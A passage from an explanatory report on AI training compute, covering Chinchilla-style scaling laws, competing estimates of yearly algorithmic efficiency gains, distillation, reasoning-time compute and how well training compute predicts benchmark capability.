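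| Model | Moles (6ND) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.009 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 0.84 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.000 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 0.98 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 67.6% |
| Megatron-Turing | 1.43 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.995 | – |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, and 82.3% to Gopher's 71.6% on a reading test taken from school exams. The two tied on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Chinchilla used about two-thirds as much compute as Megatron-Turing and beat it on four of the five tests where Hoffmann and colleagues could compare them.

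Gopher was too large for its compute budget because developers were following an earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. By the corrected formula, a balanced run could have reached Gopher's loss with 0.42 mole, half of what DeepMind used.

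The better balance doesn't explain the whole gap in scores. Chinchilla had 17% more compute by the 6ND count, which accounts for about a sixth of the predicted difference in loss. DeepMind also changed the optimizer and kept a more precise copy of the weights, and these changes alone clearly helped a model with 680 million parameters. The comparison also includes only two large runs.

GPT-3's row shows that predicted loss and test scores are only loosely connected. Its predicted loss is only 0.009 above Gopher's, a third of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, but its MMLU score is 16 points below Gopher's. The formula has no term for the quality of the training text, and OpenAI and DeepMind used different text.

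Many developers now deliberately depart from the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model, trained for longer, because it costs less to run. At one mole, a model with 8 billion parameters would train on 12.5 trillion tokens and reach a predicted loss of 2.024. A balanced run could reach that loss with a fifth of a mole, so judging the small model by its training compute alone would overestimate its performance. However, it needs only about a ninth as many operations per token it generates as the balanced one-mole model.

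### How fast training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the best-known early measurement in 2020, in the study of image classifiers that Cotra used. They calculated how many operations it took to train successive networks to match AlexNet's accuracy. The number fell 44-fold over seven years, while Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same training only 11-fold.

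Some other fields moved faster. The transformer used 61 times less compute to outperform a translation system from three years earlier. A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the compute. That would be 0.03 to 0.07 mole, depending on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that results like these depend on the chosen target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the gain from new designs looks small. It might need an enormous run to reach a hard target, and better algorithms then get nearly all the credit.

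For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They put progress into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula by replacing N and D with effective amounts that grow each year:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are growth rates fitted to the data. For models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year. Even so, Epoch AI concluded that better algorithms had contributed less than growing compute over the decade.

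Estimates from 2025 and 2026 spread much more widely:

- **1.6 times a year:** Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the model's size and data fixed.
- **3 times:** *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers this from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- **About 3.5 times:** Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a 7.5-fold gain common to all developers between periods about 20 months apart.
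- **6 times:** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine scores from many tests and get a range of 1 to 50.
- **10 times:** this is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and it includes post-training.
- **16 to 60 times:** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly cheaper models match earlier ones. Its overall guess for the following year is lower, at 20 times, with a range of 2 to 200.

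The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times, citing a 2024 study.

### Why the estimates disagree

The highest figures are for catching up, which is easier than advancing. A developer that comes second knows that the result is possible, may know how the first developer got it, and can train on the first model's output. Forecasting the best future models requires estimating how much a developer at the frontier would gain from better methods with the same compute. Measuring that directly would require training very large models with old methods.

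Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, also makes efficiency gains look larger than they are, because the small model's total normally leaves out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

MIRI's method is also noisy. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The lines imply efficiency gains ranging from about 2 times a year to 30,000 times. Their median is 16, and an average with subjective weights is 60. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that xAI had used an unusual amount of compute for Grok 3, which made its successors look efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and one Llama model lowered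 the average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median deserves more trust. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 6.3 moles of training, and the same critic still predicted that half a mole would be enough for a score of 65 a year later.

Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate is sensitive for a mathematical reason. They assume that capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better methods add Δb to capability in a year at constant compute, the annual efficiency gain is:

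e^(Δb ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of k comes from three Llama model families, each with four models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20 times. A small change in k makes a large difference to the gain because k divides the exponent.

Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing parameters and data as Chinchilla did reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and the other innovations studied add a factor of only 2.6. If this is right, a few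 inventions account for most of the progress, and developers got the full benefit only because they also scaled up. However, the experiments were tiny, all below about 10^18 FLOP.

The gain also varies by subject. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts it at 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for text prediction and general-knowledge tests, but above 10 times for mathematics and coding. Developers have worked hard on those two subjects, and some of the improvement may not carry over to others.

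All these estimates measure better methods separately from more compute, although each helps to produce the other. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the inventions would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by running many experiments.

### A one-mole run of 2021, repeated five years later

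Matching a one-mole model from October 2021 five years later, in October 2026, would take 6.022 × 10^23 / g^5 operations, where g is the annual gain. The costs below use the late-2026 rental price of $1.24 million per mole.

| Annual gain | Total gain | FLOP needed | Moles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 10 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 0.1 | $120,000 |
| 3 times | 243 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.004 | $5,100 |
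| 10 times | 100,000 | 6.0 × 10^18 | 0.00001 | $12 |
| 20 times | 3.2 million | 1.9 × 10^17 | 0.0000003 | $0.40 |

The last two rows are not believable. At 10 times a year, the run would need slightly less compute than the small translation transformer of 2017, and at 20 times a year, it would need less than half as much as AlexNet. The high rates come mostly from periods of two years or less, so extending them over five years is a mistake. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own guess of 10 times a year, which implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, models released almost six years apart.

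An observed case falls between the extremes. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training run by a major developer that passed a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It shrank from about 0.21 mole in January 2023 to 0.004 mole roughly two years later, or about sevenfold a year. With small developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold. Distillation could produce a drop that large, though the paper doesn't establish that it did.

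The clearest recent example near one mole is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, it used the same training compute as GPT-3, about half a mole, and scored substantially higher than GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's earlier models, Epoch AI estimated that training had become 2 to 5 times as efficient each year. Over the five years between the two models, that compounds to a factor of 37 to 4,300, so the older methods would have needed between 19 and 2,200 moles to match gpt-oss-20b. Some of the gain may come from distillation, in which case half a mole doesn't include all the compute used to create the model.

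### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, pretraining compute was a fair summary of what went into a language model. Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning now raise scores without more pretraining, which is how GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without reasoning, shows the effect within a single model. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that it scored 50 on the index of ten benchmarks with reasoning and 41 without. Both scores correspond to the same amount of training compute.

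Inference compute is easy to estimate. The balanced one-mole model has 74 billion parameters, so each token it writes takes about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP:

- A 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP.
- A 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP.
- About 400 million such chains take one mole, as much as the training.

Even a long answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of the training run, so a developer can raise scores on a difficult test by using 20 times as much compute on each question. Serving the same answers to millions of people is expensive, so a test score is a less complete guide to what users will get.

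Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because developers publish so little about it that Epoch AI sees no reliable way to estimate its growth. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Whether later models gained more is unknown.

### Compute and measured capability

Single benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale:

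score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. Training compute is not an input, so the results can be used to test fairly how well compute predicts capability.

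Within a family of similar models, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase. Across developers, the order is less tidy:

| Model | Training compute (moles) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 56 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 110 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 250 | 2.26 |
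| Grok 4 | 830 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | Probably under 110 | 2.65 |

Compute tripled from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which alone would predict a gain of 0.19, but the actual gain was 0.49. GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Several of the compute figures are poorly supported, but even a large error in any one of them would not explain GPT-5's gain by compute alone.

Capability across the whole frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods would have added about 0.30 at constant compute, so growing compute accounted for a little under half of the rise. The estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute's share might have been anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

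Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role, attributing 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it, based on MMLU-Pro scores for models released up to March 2025. This is probably too high. They compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2-70B, which they treat as the best model of its period, and estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. Since Llama 2-70B used 1.4 moles, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 7,000 moles, more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figures, compute grew about 76-fold and contributed half as much to the improvement. GPT-4 came out in the same period as Llama 2-70B, and compute grew only threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

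Their results for all 809 models are more useful for judging a single run. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. But compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, a one-mole model could plausibly perform like a typical model trained with anywhere from 0.16 to 6.4 moles of operations.

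In the newest data, training compute looks like an even weaker guide to a model's capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Over longer periods the index correlates strongly with training compute, but Epoch AI notes that it also correlates strongly with release date, which is much easier to find out. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. There is no public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that score came from a larger run.
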